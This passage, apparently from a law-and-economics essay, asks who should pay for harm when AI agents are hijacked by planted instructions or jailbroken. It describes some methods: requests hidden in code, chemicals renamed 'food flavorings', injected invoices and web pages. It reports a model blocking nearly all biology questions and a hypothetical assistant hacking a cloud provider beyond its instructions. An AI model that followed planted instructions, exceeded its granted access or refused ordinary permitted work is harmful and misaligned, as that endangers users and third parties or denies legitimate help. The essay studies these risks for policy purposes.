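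The part of the loss that falls on other people is an externality. *Legal Theory*, a Harvard guide to law and economics, gives the example of someone who could install a device to prevent a neighbour's injury. The device costs less than the injury, but they won't install it if they don't have to pay for the injury.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied this reasoning to computer security, using disputes over cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that problems are likely whenever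 the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that flood a website with traffic from other people's infected computers. Varian thought people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. He proposed charging the operators of the networks where the traffic started, since they could press their users to install protection or provide it for them.

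### Buyers who cannot judge security

A buyer who would bear the whole loss may still get poor security if it can't tell which product is safe. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are for sale. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

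If two companies both describe their assistants as secure, the accountants won't pay extra for a claim they can't check, so a developer that spent more on hijacking defences may not get its money back. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks.

Independent testing could help, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays for it. Under an American scheme called the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. A later European scheme had sellers pay, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. CAISI's tests are closer to the American scheme. A developer's system card can be weaker evidence than either, because the developer often runs the tests and decides which results to publish.

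### Who could prevent each harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* offers a way to decide who should take precautions. As the Federalist Society explains it, the party that can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should, in some situations, pay to prevent it. Lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider".

The table applies this to both attacks. It leaves out the user's part in jailbreaking, because there the user is the attacker.

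| Party and attack | What it can do | Main cost | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, hijacking | Train the model to distrust outside text; add filters | Research and computing | Sales, if customers can see the difference |
| Developer, jailbreaking | Train refusals; screen requests and answers; ban accounts | Computing, and honest users turned away | Little directly, but a better reputation and less trouble with governments |
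| Deployer, hijacking | Narrow permissions; isolate the agent; keep logs | A less useful agent | Avoids losses to its own money, data and systems |
| Deployer, jailbreaking | Check who its users are and watch for misuse | Staff time, and less privacy for users | Little, unless victims trace the harm to it |
| User, hijacking | Grant fewer permissions; check actions before approving them | Time and attention | Protects its own accounts and data |
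| Third party, either attack | Verify unusual messages; keep its own software repaired | Time and money | Avoids its own losses, but often can't see the danger coming |

The deployer can usually prevent the worst losses from hijacking most easily. Unlike the developer, the accountants know that their assistant never needs to send a tax return to an unfamiliar address. Developers can make prevention easier. The Frontier Model Forum describes controls that grant an agent access to sensitive information only once, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

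Prevention may cost less when the developer does it, if one improvement protects many customers. If 10,000 firms would each have to spend $500 to block the same attack, they would spend $5 million in total, so a developer that could block it for $1 million should do so. But Rescorla notes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. Agents therefore still need narrow permissions, even if the developer improves the model.

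Users have limited ability to prevent harm themselves. A bookkeeper can approve each action before the assistant takes it, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users will click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

For weapons, the developer of a hosted model can probably prevent harm with the least effort of the four parties, since it sees every request and can apply one filter to all of them. Fraud is harder for the developer to filter because a letter from a bank looks much the same whether a bank employee or a fraudster asked for it. The accountants can more easily notice that their bookkeeper has no reason to write as a bank, and the pensioner's real bank could delay a suspicious payment.

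The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among all these parties and wants each to have guidance on the parts it controls. This helps establish who can do what, but it doesn't rank the parties by cost or explain who should pay when one of them does nothing.

The accountants and their developer can settle that question in a contract, but the pensioners can't, because they don't know they are at risk until the letters arrive and the developer doesn't know who they are. The developer may therefore skip even a very cheap precaution against jailbreaking unless it has some other reason to take it.

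### What Anthropic spends on jailbreak defences

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, the smaller AI systems it uses as filters, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

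Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the first version. Attackers could also get around it by scattering a harmful request through a long piece of computer code, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that read the question and answer together caught more of these tricks but used about 50% more computation than the first version. The team then put a lighter classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of conversations to the more demanding one. In the final design, the first check reuses calculations that the model made while writing its answer.

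The new system required about 1% more computing on one large model. In a month of real traffic on another model, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 per million under the old system. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. Experts did this against an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

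Actual costs can be higher than 1%. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He wrote that they reduce the company's profit margins but that using them is "the right thing to do".

Turning customers away may cost more than the computing does. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It expected to frustrate many legitimate biologists, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic had widened what it calls the "safety margin", the band of harmless or low-risk requests that it blocks to be more confident of catching harmful ones. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted the company as saying that Fable 5's safeguards were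 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct refusals, so it doesn't show how many honest users were blocked.

According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August, although it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The company had accepted a commercial cost to protect third parties, then reduced that cost once it could block fewer harmless requests.

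This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the prediction, but it comes from one company. Amodei says some other developers use similar classifiers and some do not. Published jailbreaks worked easily on the open-weight models, as the prediction would suggest.

### Why hijacking persists

The simple prediction assumes that whoever suffers a loss can prevent it. A developer loses nothing directly when a stranger steals the accountants' email. It loses only if the accountants discover the theft, blame the model, and change supplier or make the developer pay under a contract. For the developer, hijacking is therefore partly an externality too, and customers who can't compare products do little to correct it.

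Hijacking is also technically harder to stop than biological misuse. A weapons classifier can screen by subject, and a worried developer can block nearly the whole subject, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A planted instruction may be as ordinary as a request to forward a file. A developer can't block all outside text either, because an email assistant, for example, has to read email.

Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro seventeen times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Some developers had evidently found better defences than others, or given the problem more attention. If customers had been able to see those differences and cared about them, developers with weaker defences would have had a stronger reason to improve them.

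Customers may also want other things more than security. Anderson argued that software companies gain so much from reaching a market early that it can be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security also makes a product harder to build on, which can drive away the software developers a platform needs. An assistant that asks permission before sending every email can similarly drive away users.

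Some deployers may be spending about the right amount to prevent hijacking. Since hijackings account for only 2 of the 72 incidents of real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, a firm might reasonably accept some risk in exchange for a more useful agent. The fact that hijackings still happen doesn't prove that anyone has been careless. The case for more spending is stronger when the agent holds other people's records, because the firm then bears only part of the total losses.

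Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, as the American banks showed. The Frontier Model Forum lists many defences against hijacking, including special training, filters and limits on which links an agent may open, but gives no costs for them. The figures for jailbreak classifiers are much more precise, and that alone can make jailbreaking look like the only problem on which developers spend heavily.

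### Why a developer might protect outsiders

Harm to third parties can also hurt the developer by damaging its reputation. If a terrorist used Claude to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would probably lose customers and staff even if no court ordered it to pay anything. Ordinary fraud does much less damage to the developer's reputation, because a pensioner who falls for a fraudulent letter may never learn that a model wrote it.

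Governments can impose costs sooner. In 2026 the United States placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a jailbreak. Whatever its other motives, Anthropic then had a direct commercial reason to fix a weakness that mainly endangered other people. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

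Developers may also be preparing for regulation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and would let the government block a release. The tests would cover four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, but the proposal doesn't mention attackers hijacking customers' agents. A company that already pays for classifiers would benefit from a law that made its rivals pay for them too. Amodei describes the present situation as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can cut costs by dropping its classifiers and nothing requires it to keep them.

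The last explanation is that the people who run these companies care about the victims. Amodei's claim to be doing the right thing is more credible because Anthropic has lost margin and frustrated biologists, though the claim itself is easy to make. Values and self-interest are hard to separate. Reputation and government pressure would lead a company to focus on spectacular harms that people could trace to its model, and Anthropic's published classifier tests do focus on weapons. But a company that only wanted to save lives might make the same choice, since Amodei thinks a biological attack could cause millions of casualties.

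Some of Anthropic's other safeguards protect the company itself. According to Anthropic, a weaker model may answer many of the requests that Fable's classifiers block, but attempts to extract Fable's reasoning get no answer. Competitors could use that reasoning to train their own models. The difference may be because a weaker model's answer is often harmless, but its reasoning could still be worth copying.

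Customers do object when safeguards get in their way. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's invisible safeguards on the development of advanced language models. The company agreed to make them visible, and warned that users might see more mistaken blocks as it adapted its classifiers to new threats. Honest users notice when they are mistakenly refused, but the people protected by a correct refusal usually never hear of it. Commercial pressure therefore tends to loosen safeguards over time unless government, staff or concern about reputation counteracts it.

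The fall in the computing cost of jailbreak defences from 23.7% to about 1% may matter as much as any motive. A developer that bears only a small share of the harm from jailbreaks may still adopt a defence that costs almost nothing. Protection would then become more common even if companies were no more generous, so research on cheaper defences can help people whom the market otherwise neglects.

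### Developers that give their weights away

A developer that sells access to a hosted model can improve its safeguards every week and keep the customers who value them. A developer that publishes a model's weights earns little from later improvements, because people can keep using the old copy without paying for the new one. It also can't recall those copies, and Rescorla warns that new methods of removing safeguards may work on a model that seemed safe when it was released.

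The developer of a downloadable model has to pay for most of the model's protection before release, when it knows least about future attacks. After release, the developer may still care about its reputation or earn money from a hosted version of the same model, but better filters on the hosted version don't protect the downloaded copies.

Releasing a model for download, as with GLM-5.2, affects hijacking and jailbreaks differently. A firm that runs the model itself has reason to add its own defences against hijacking. A criminal who runs it has no reason to add defences, and there is no longer a hosting service that might have stopped a jailbreak.

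### Companies that cannot pay for a disaster

Making a company pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to take care, but only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000. In the formula above, the company's assets, y, replace the larger loss, ℓ, so the company minimises x + p(x)y.

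Suppose a developer has $2 billion and its model could contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the annual chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. This would prevent an average of $100 million in losses a year, so society should want it. But the developer can't pay more than the $2 billion it has, so the precaution would save it only $2 million a year in expected payments. If it considered only those payments, it would refuse.

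The assets a company would need for the precaution to be worthwhile to it depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careful, it would need more than $50 billion. Under negligence, where a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing, $25 billion would be enough, because the precaution would remove the whole expected payment instead of half of it. Shavell shows more generally that the problem is less severe under negligence but does not disappear.

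Shavell (2005) adds that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause engage in harmful activities too often. A developer might release a dangerous model because it would keep all the profit from a success and could lose no more than its assets in a disaster. Reputation has the same limit, since customers can't further punish a company that has already lost everything.

No company could compensate the victims of a biological attack that killed millions, so the threat of paying damages is weakest, relative to the harm, for the danger that the classifiers target. This makes Anthropic's spending on biological safeguards harder to explain by fear of lawsuits alone.

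Small deployers can be judgment-proof too. The accounting firm might have $300,000 in assets and hold tax records whose theft could cost its clients $3 million. Even if the firm were liable for every stolen record, it would treat the theft as a $300,000 loss because it couldn't pay more, so it might connect the assistant to more files than it should.

Shavell explains why such firms may not buy enough insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. A government could make insurance compulsory, so that the firm's premium reflected the harm it was expected to cause. That works well only if the insurer can check how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. An insurer could check an agent's permissions fairly easily, but might struggle to judge how well a developer watches for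 misuse. If it couldn't tell, the insured firm might take less care than before, since its own money would no longer be at risk.

A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude some firms that could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst possible accident. A chemical plant might cause $100,000 in expected losses and several million in a disaster, and a firm willing to pay the $100,000 should often be allowed to operate. The same requirement for AI would favour the largest developers, including any that were careless.

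## What deployers and users can recover through contract, insurance and injury claims

Suppose a stranger emails the accounting firm a $40,000 invoice containing hidden instructions, and the firm's AI assistant pays it. The stranger empties the receiving account within the hour. The same week, the shopping assistant that the bookkeeper uses at home with his debit card follows an instruction planted on a web page and spends $400 at a fake shop. The police are unlikely to find either thief, so the firm and the bookkeeper can only recover their money from a bank, a company that supplied the assistant or its model, or an insurer.

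### Whether the agent had authority to pay

US law treats the two payments differently. The firm's transfer falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, a bank and its business customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if the customer never authorised it. The assistant used the firm's login and passed the bank's checks, so the firm will probably bear the $40,000 loss.

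The bookkeeper has more protection. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits his loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if he reports it within two days of discovering it. The limit is $500 if he reports it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) adds that the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised a disputed payment.

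These limits apply only to unauthorised payments. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the definition, under which a payment is unauthorised if someone without actual authority made it and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), official guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed, which leaves the consumer fully liable. But the guidance treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or login through fraud or robbery.

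A hijacked agent fits neither example. The bookkeeper willingly gave his assistant the card, so his case resembles that of the overspending relative. But the thief chose where the money went, and the bookkeeper never gave the thief the card. His bank would say that the assistant made the payment, while he would say that the thief made it using the assistant as a tool. The guidance on fraud helps him less than it seems to, because the thief never obtained his card details.

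Lawyers disagree about how a court would decide. In disputes between users and banks, Goodwin sees little doubt that anyone who shares a login with an agent, whether a person or an AI, has to bear the resulting payments, unless the user had told the bank that the agent's permission was withdrawn or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association lists payments by a compromised agent as an open question, and Dickinson Bradshaw, another law firm, warned in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks might end up covering agents' mistakes. Goodwin's view is convincing when an agent misunderstands its user, which closely resembles the case of the relative with the card, but less so when an outsider with no authority hijacks the agent and directs the payment.

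Other governments are still considering the question. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on October 6, 2026, the UK Treasury asked whether rules on consent and unauthorised payments need updating for agents. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a separate government plan names uncertainty over liability as a barrier to adopting AI in finance.

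If the bookkeeper had paid by credit card, Regulation Z would also have limited his loss to $50, unless whoever paid had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes too far. But the bookkeeper could also have disputed the purchase because the fake shop never delivered the goods, and he could have won without anyone deciding whether the assistant had authority. The merchant normally bears the loss in such a dispute, although a bank would presumably have to if the fake shop had disappeared.

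### What the payment networks add

The card networks promise more than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised payments, but this promise also depends on what "unauthorised" means. According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, Visa's rules make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow (2026), a payment-dispute company, reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms on October 24, 2026, but no separate dispute rules for agents. American Express has been more generous, committing to back purchases made by registered agents, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*. The bookkeeper's chances of getting his money back may therefore depend on which card he gave his assistant.

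Recovery also depends on the records. To prove a hijacking, the bookkeeper needs to show what the assistant read just before it paid. Visa requires order confirmations to stay on file for 120 days, but TinyFish found no place in the card networks' public dispute guides for the user's original request or the agent's reasons for its choice. Without that evidence, a hijacked purchase can look like one the bookkeeper simply regrets.

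Some newer payment systems create better evidence and limit what a hijacker can do. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a Google protocol that requires signed records of the user's instructions and the contents of the shopping cart. A system from Stripe and OpenAI gives the agent a token that works only for one merchant and one total amount. Such a token would stop a hijacker from redirecting a purchase the bookkeeper had already approved. It would help less if the planted text had already led the assistant to choose the fake shop.

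A user whose agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, may have none of these protections. According to FBT Gibbons, neither the buyer nor the bank has a right to reverse payments made through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly.

| How the agent paid | Main US rule | Who probably bears a hijacked payment |
|---|---|---|
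| Business bank transfer | Binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The business |
| Consumer debit card | Consumer's loss limited if the payment was unauthorised | The consumer or the bank; the law is unsettled |
| Consumer credit card | A similar limit, plus a right to dispute undelivered goods | The merchant or a bank, if nothing arrived |
| Stablecoin through x402 | No right to reverse the payment | The consumer |

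### When a deployer answers to its users

If his bank refuses to pay, the bookkeeper can turn to the company that runs his shopping assistant. Goodwin sees more legal risk in these disputes, because payment law leaves them to general legal principles and the facts of each case. One of its examples is an agent that follows every instruction but books a flight with a one-hour connection, which is too short for the passenger to clear customs and recheck bags. A hijacking raises less doubt about what the user authorized, because nobody could read the bookkeeper's request as permission to pay a thief.

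Under a company's terms, the user may have accepted the risk. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a fictional company that sells a personal assistant under terms that make users responsible for everything it does, including unexpected actions. Real terms can be similar. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes JPMorgan Chase's terms for customers who use outside agents with its services, which make the customer responsible even if the agent exceeds its authority. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such terms, so it has a reason to pick out the harshest ones.

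*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known ruling against a deployer. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The customer received about C$812, including interest and fees.

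The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't involve an attack on the chatbot. The tribunal based liability on negligence, so an airline whose chatbot repeated a lie planted by a stranger could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. A deployer that let its assistant read outside text without protection would find that argument hard to make. Prompt injection tops OWASP's list of risks, so the deployer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable.

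An assistant's promises can also bind its deployer. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a business must honour a promise if its own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent had the authority to make it. A customer who accepts an ordinary refund offer from a shop's chatbot may reasonably believe this, but the visitor who manipulated the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Tahoe for one dollar could hardly claim to.

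Courts are still working out how far these principles reach. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the supplier of AI screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A supplier may therefore face claims directly from people affected by its product, even if another company deployed it. In March 2026, another court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit.

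Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A deployer whose assistant was hijacked can still blame the attacker, but it then has to explain why the assistant was able to send money to an unknown recipient.

### What the firm can claim from its suppliers

The accounting firm still has to come up with $40,000. Its contract with the developer probably contains a warranty, which is a promise about how the product will perform, and a cap on what the developer will pay if the product falls short. It may also contain an indemnity, in which the developer agrees to cover certain claims that others make against the firm.

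In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Their customer indemnities applied to intellectual property claims, so they did not cover money stolen by a hijacker. If the accountants had paid $6,000 that year, they could recover at most $6,000. They would first have to show that the developer had broken a promise, and neither company promised that its models would resist every planted instruction. With a 30% chance of winning the full $6,000, the claim would be worth $1,800 on average, before legal costs.

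Software companies that build products on these models have written their own terms. PromptArmor reports that Docker, which makes tools for programmers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not anyone authorised it or could have foreseen it. Customers must also cover Docker's losses if an outsider sues over an agent's actions, so a customer whose agent is hijacked could end up owing Docker money.

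Splunk, a data-analysis software company, seems to accept responsibility for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Customers are responsible for misconfiguration and for failing to supervise the AI. After a hijacking, the customer could call the model defective for following an attacker's instructions, and Splunk could respond that the customer should have checked what the model was doing. Since no developer has produced a model that resists every attack, a supplier could plausibly argue that its product was no worse than customers should expect.

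ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated speech and video, relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but disclaims liability for the output of outside providers. A deployer with terms like these may have no claim against its supplier and no contract with the developer whose model failed. Under a rule called privity, the deployer generally can't enforce the developer's promises to the supplier.

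Large customers can negotiate their contracts. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that deployers ask for an indemnity covering an agent's unauthorised conduct, and expects suppliers to require human oversight in return. If the accountants agreed to have someone approve every payment and later switched the approvals off to save time, they might lose the indemnity.

### Why a negligence claim usually fails

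The firm could instead sue the developer for negligence, but under the economic loss rule, American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, meaning nobody was hurt and no property other than the product was damaged. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that companies operating oil tankers could not use tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to recover for faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. The court left such losses to contract law because commercial buyers can bargain for a better warranty.

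The same reasoning counts against the accountants. They bought the assistant at a price that reflected the cap on the developer's liability. If they could recover the full $40,000 through a negligence claim, the cap would have little effect, and the developer would have to charge all its customers more. Courts also worry that financial losses spread without any obvious limit. If the theft made the firm late in paying its staff, some of them might miss their rent, and their landlords might miss mortgage payments.

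The first reason depends on the buyer understanding the risk and being able to bargain over it. A small accounting firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms and can't easily tell how well a model resists hijacking, so the rule is harder to justify for the firm than for a tanker operator buying turbines. The rule also has exceptions, particularly for fraud, so a developer that lied about its test results would face much more legal risk than one that honestly sold a weak model.

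### People who chose the agent and people who did not

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses economics to ask what liability rules should be. The answer depends partly on whether the person harmed chose to rely on the agent, as a client does when replacing a lawyer with an AI tool. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car made no such choice.

Leaving losses with the people who chose an agent encourages them to check its work and, if they are well informed, to prefer developers whose agents make fewer mistakes. But a developer can't fully predict how its agent will behave, so it can't fully inform its customers. For complex systems, Herbosch therefore favours making the developer pay whether or not it was careful, but pay less if the deployer was careless. Deployers would have to take more care when the developer gives them better information.

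People who did not choose the agent often can't protect themselves, and may not know it exists. Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer. But AI can also benefit people who don't pay for it, such as other road users when cars become safer. Making companies pay for all the harm while they receive only part of the benefit could discourage useful products, so Herbosch suggests insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover some of the losses.

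Under this approach, the accountants could recover much more than most contracts allow. If a court found them 60% responsible because they let the assistant pay new suppliers without approval, the developer would owe them $16,000, compared with at most $6,000 under the cap. The results of the Gray Swan competition support Herbosch's concern about information, because some models were far easier to hijack than others and few buyers could have known which. But developers now warn openly about hijacking, and under Herbosch's test each clear warning shifts more responsibility to the deployer.

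The bookkeeper falls between the two groups when he uses the assistant at work. His employer chose it, but he sees what it does every day and may be best placed to notice a strange payment. It would be unfair to treat him as someone who freely accepted the risk, though he is less helpless than the cyclist.

### Singapore's test case

IMDA wrote its paper after discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group considered how the law would apply to a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her personal AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before doing anything sensitive. When it can't open a document containing her details, it hacks the cloud provider storing it, disrupting the provider's service and exposing other customers' data.

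It isn't clear who was at fault. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably, and the company selling the assistant could have tested it better or required approval for risky actions. Alice had already told the assistant to ask her first. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that the law should expect her to watch the assistant constantly. It also accepted that the break-in might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

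Most of the group thought existing contract and negligence law could handle many such cases, though victims would struggle to prove what had gone wrong. Some members preferred strict liability, under which one company might have to compensate the victim and could then recover shares from the others. Critics feared open-ended liability and thought it unfair to treat careful and careless companies alike. Possible compromises included capping the amount owed, or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or sales to consumers.

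A claim over a hijacked assistant avoids some of these difficulties. A court may doubt that anyone could have foreseen a burglary by a booking assistant, but theft through planted instructions is a well-known danger. The law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The bookkeeper may also have the planted text as evidence, whereas Alice's case depends partly on the assistant's written reasoning, which may not reflect why it acted.

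He still has to deal with the disclaimer in the company's terms and the cost of suing over $400. The IMDA group worried that if every company disclaims responsibility, most of the risk will fall on users, who have the least power to negotiate. Singapore and the European Union already restrict some disclaimers. The group also suggested faster procedures for consumers' AI disputes, and rules that would require companies to keep records or would shift the burden of proof. For a loss this small, a cheap tribunal like the one in *Moffatt* would probably help more than a change in negligence law.

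### When an injured user got past the safeguards

Users have a stronger claim when they suffer physical harm, because the economic loss rule doesn't apply. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. Their claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn of the product's dangers.

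OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His parents alleged that ChatGPT itself had suggested a way around them.

This defence treats the user's jailbreak as misuse of the product. But misuse doesn't necessarily defeat a product liability claim if the maker should have expected it and could have made the product safer. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a company tested its AI against foreseeable misuse and whether a safer design was feasible. Developers test their models against jailbreaks before release, so they can't easily say they never expected users to try them. They can still argue that no feasible safeguard would have prevented the death, or that something else caused it. A user's age and state of mind matter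 too, since it would be harsh to hold a teenager in crisis to the standard of an adult testing a chatbot's limits.

The law can therefore offer more to the family of a user who jailbroke a model than to a firm that did nothing wrong and lost money to a hijacker. Courts protect people's lives more than their money, and a business can usually insure against theft.

### What insurers cover

General liability insurance is the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or defames them. Many US insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so two accounting firms with similar policies may have quite different cover.

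The exclusions hardly affect whether the firm can recover its missing $40,000, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a business's own stolen money. Crime or cyber insurance might, although such policies often pay less when a thief tricks a business into sending money than when a thief breaks into its systems. A hijacking resembles both, so the firm could have a similar argument with its insurer to the one the bookkeeper has with his bank.

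Insurers have also begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This may not cover hijacking, because an attack can succeed even when the tool performs as expected. If a supplier correctly says that its assistant resists 99% of attacks, the firm can still lose $40,000 to one of the other 1%.

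The general liability exclusions could most hurt the people a deployer's AI injures or defames. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant changes a patient's dose after reading a planted instruction, and the patient wins $1 million in court. If the clinic has $200,000 in assets and its insurance excludes AI, the patient can collect no more than $200,000. A bystander injured by the clinic's AI would have the same problem. Both depend on insurance the clinic chose, and neither would probably know about the exclusion until after the injury.

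## What third parties can recover under United States law

Suppose one of the bookkeeper's letters persuades a pensioner to send him $20,000. She can sue him, but he has spent the money. Her bank probably owes her nothing, because she made the payment herself. She never accepted the developer's terms, so its disclaimers don't bind her, but she also has no contract to enforce. She would have to rely on tort law to recover anything from the developer.

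In a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. She would also have to show that the bookkeeper's crime doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility, and that the law compensates her kind of loss. State courts decide most of these points, and they don't all agree.

### A fraud victim's claim against the developer

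Courts usually recognise a duty of care when a defendant's own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they are more reluctant when a criminal has used the defendant's product. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that gun makers had marketed their products carelessly. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because the group of possible victims was so large and the link between any one maker and any one shooting was remote.

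The developer of a hosted model is more closely involved in a user's crime than a gun maker is, because it processes each request and can refuse it or close the account. The developer would probably compare itself to the social media companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that they had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had failed to remove it. But a model that writes a fraudulent letter contributes more to the fraud than a platform that only transmits the letter.

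To prove a breach, the pensioner has to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken. If the bookkeeper used a jailbreak that had been public for months, she could argue that the developer should have blocked it. The developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals had also failed to block it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. The pensioner's difficulty is that requests for help with fraud are much harder to filter than requests about weapons.

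A claimant has to show that the breach more likely than not caused her loss, and the probabilities alone could defeat her claim. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper found ten victims with the assistant and would have found two by writing letters by hand. Each victim has an 80% chance of being among the eight he reached only because of the assistant, so all ten could win, including the two he would have defrauded anyway. If he would have found eight victims with a free open-weight model instead, the chance falls to 20%. All ten would then lose, even though two of them would have kept their savings without the assistant.

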